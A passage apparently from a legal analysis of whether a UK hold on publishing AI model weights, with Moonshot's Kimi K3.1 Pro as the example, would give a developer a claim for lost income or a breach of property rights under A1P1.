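A developer that wants to give its weights away has an even weaker claim to lost income, because people don't pay to download them, though it may still make money from the same model. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, began selling access on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If a UK hold had covered only the weights, Moonshot could have gone on selling access to British customers. If the hold had covered both the weights and access, Moonshot, like Larkfield, could have claimed for any signed British contracts.

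Published weights cannot be recalled, so it is hard to devise a milder measure than a hold. But the hold would achieve very little if the developer published the weights in another country, since anyone in Britain could still download them. A court might then doubt that the hold improved public safety enough to justify even a small loss. The developer's chance of proving a breach of A1P1 based on the free release alone is probably below 5%. A developer that mainly wants to share its work would do better to argue that the hold interferes with its freedom of expression.
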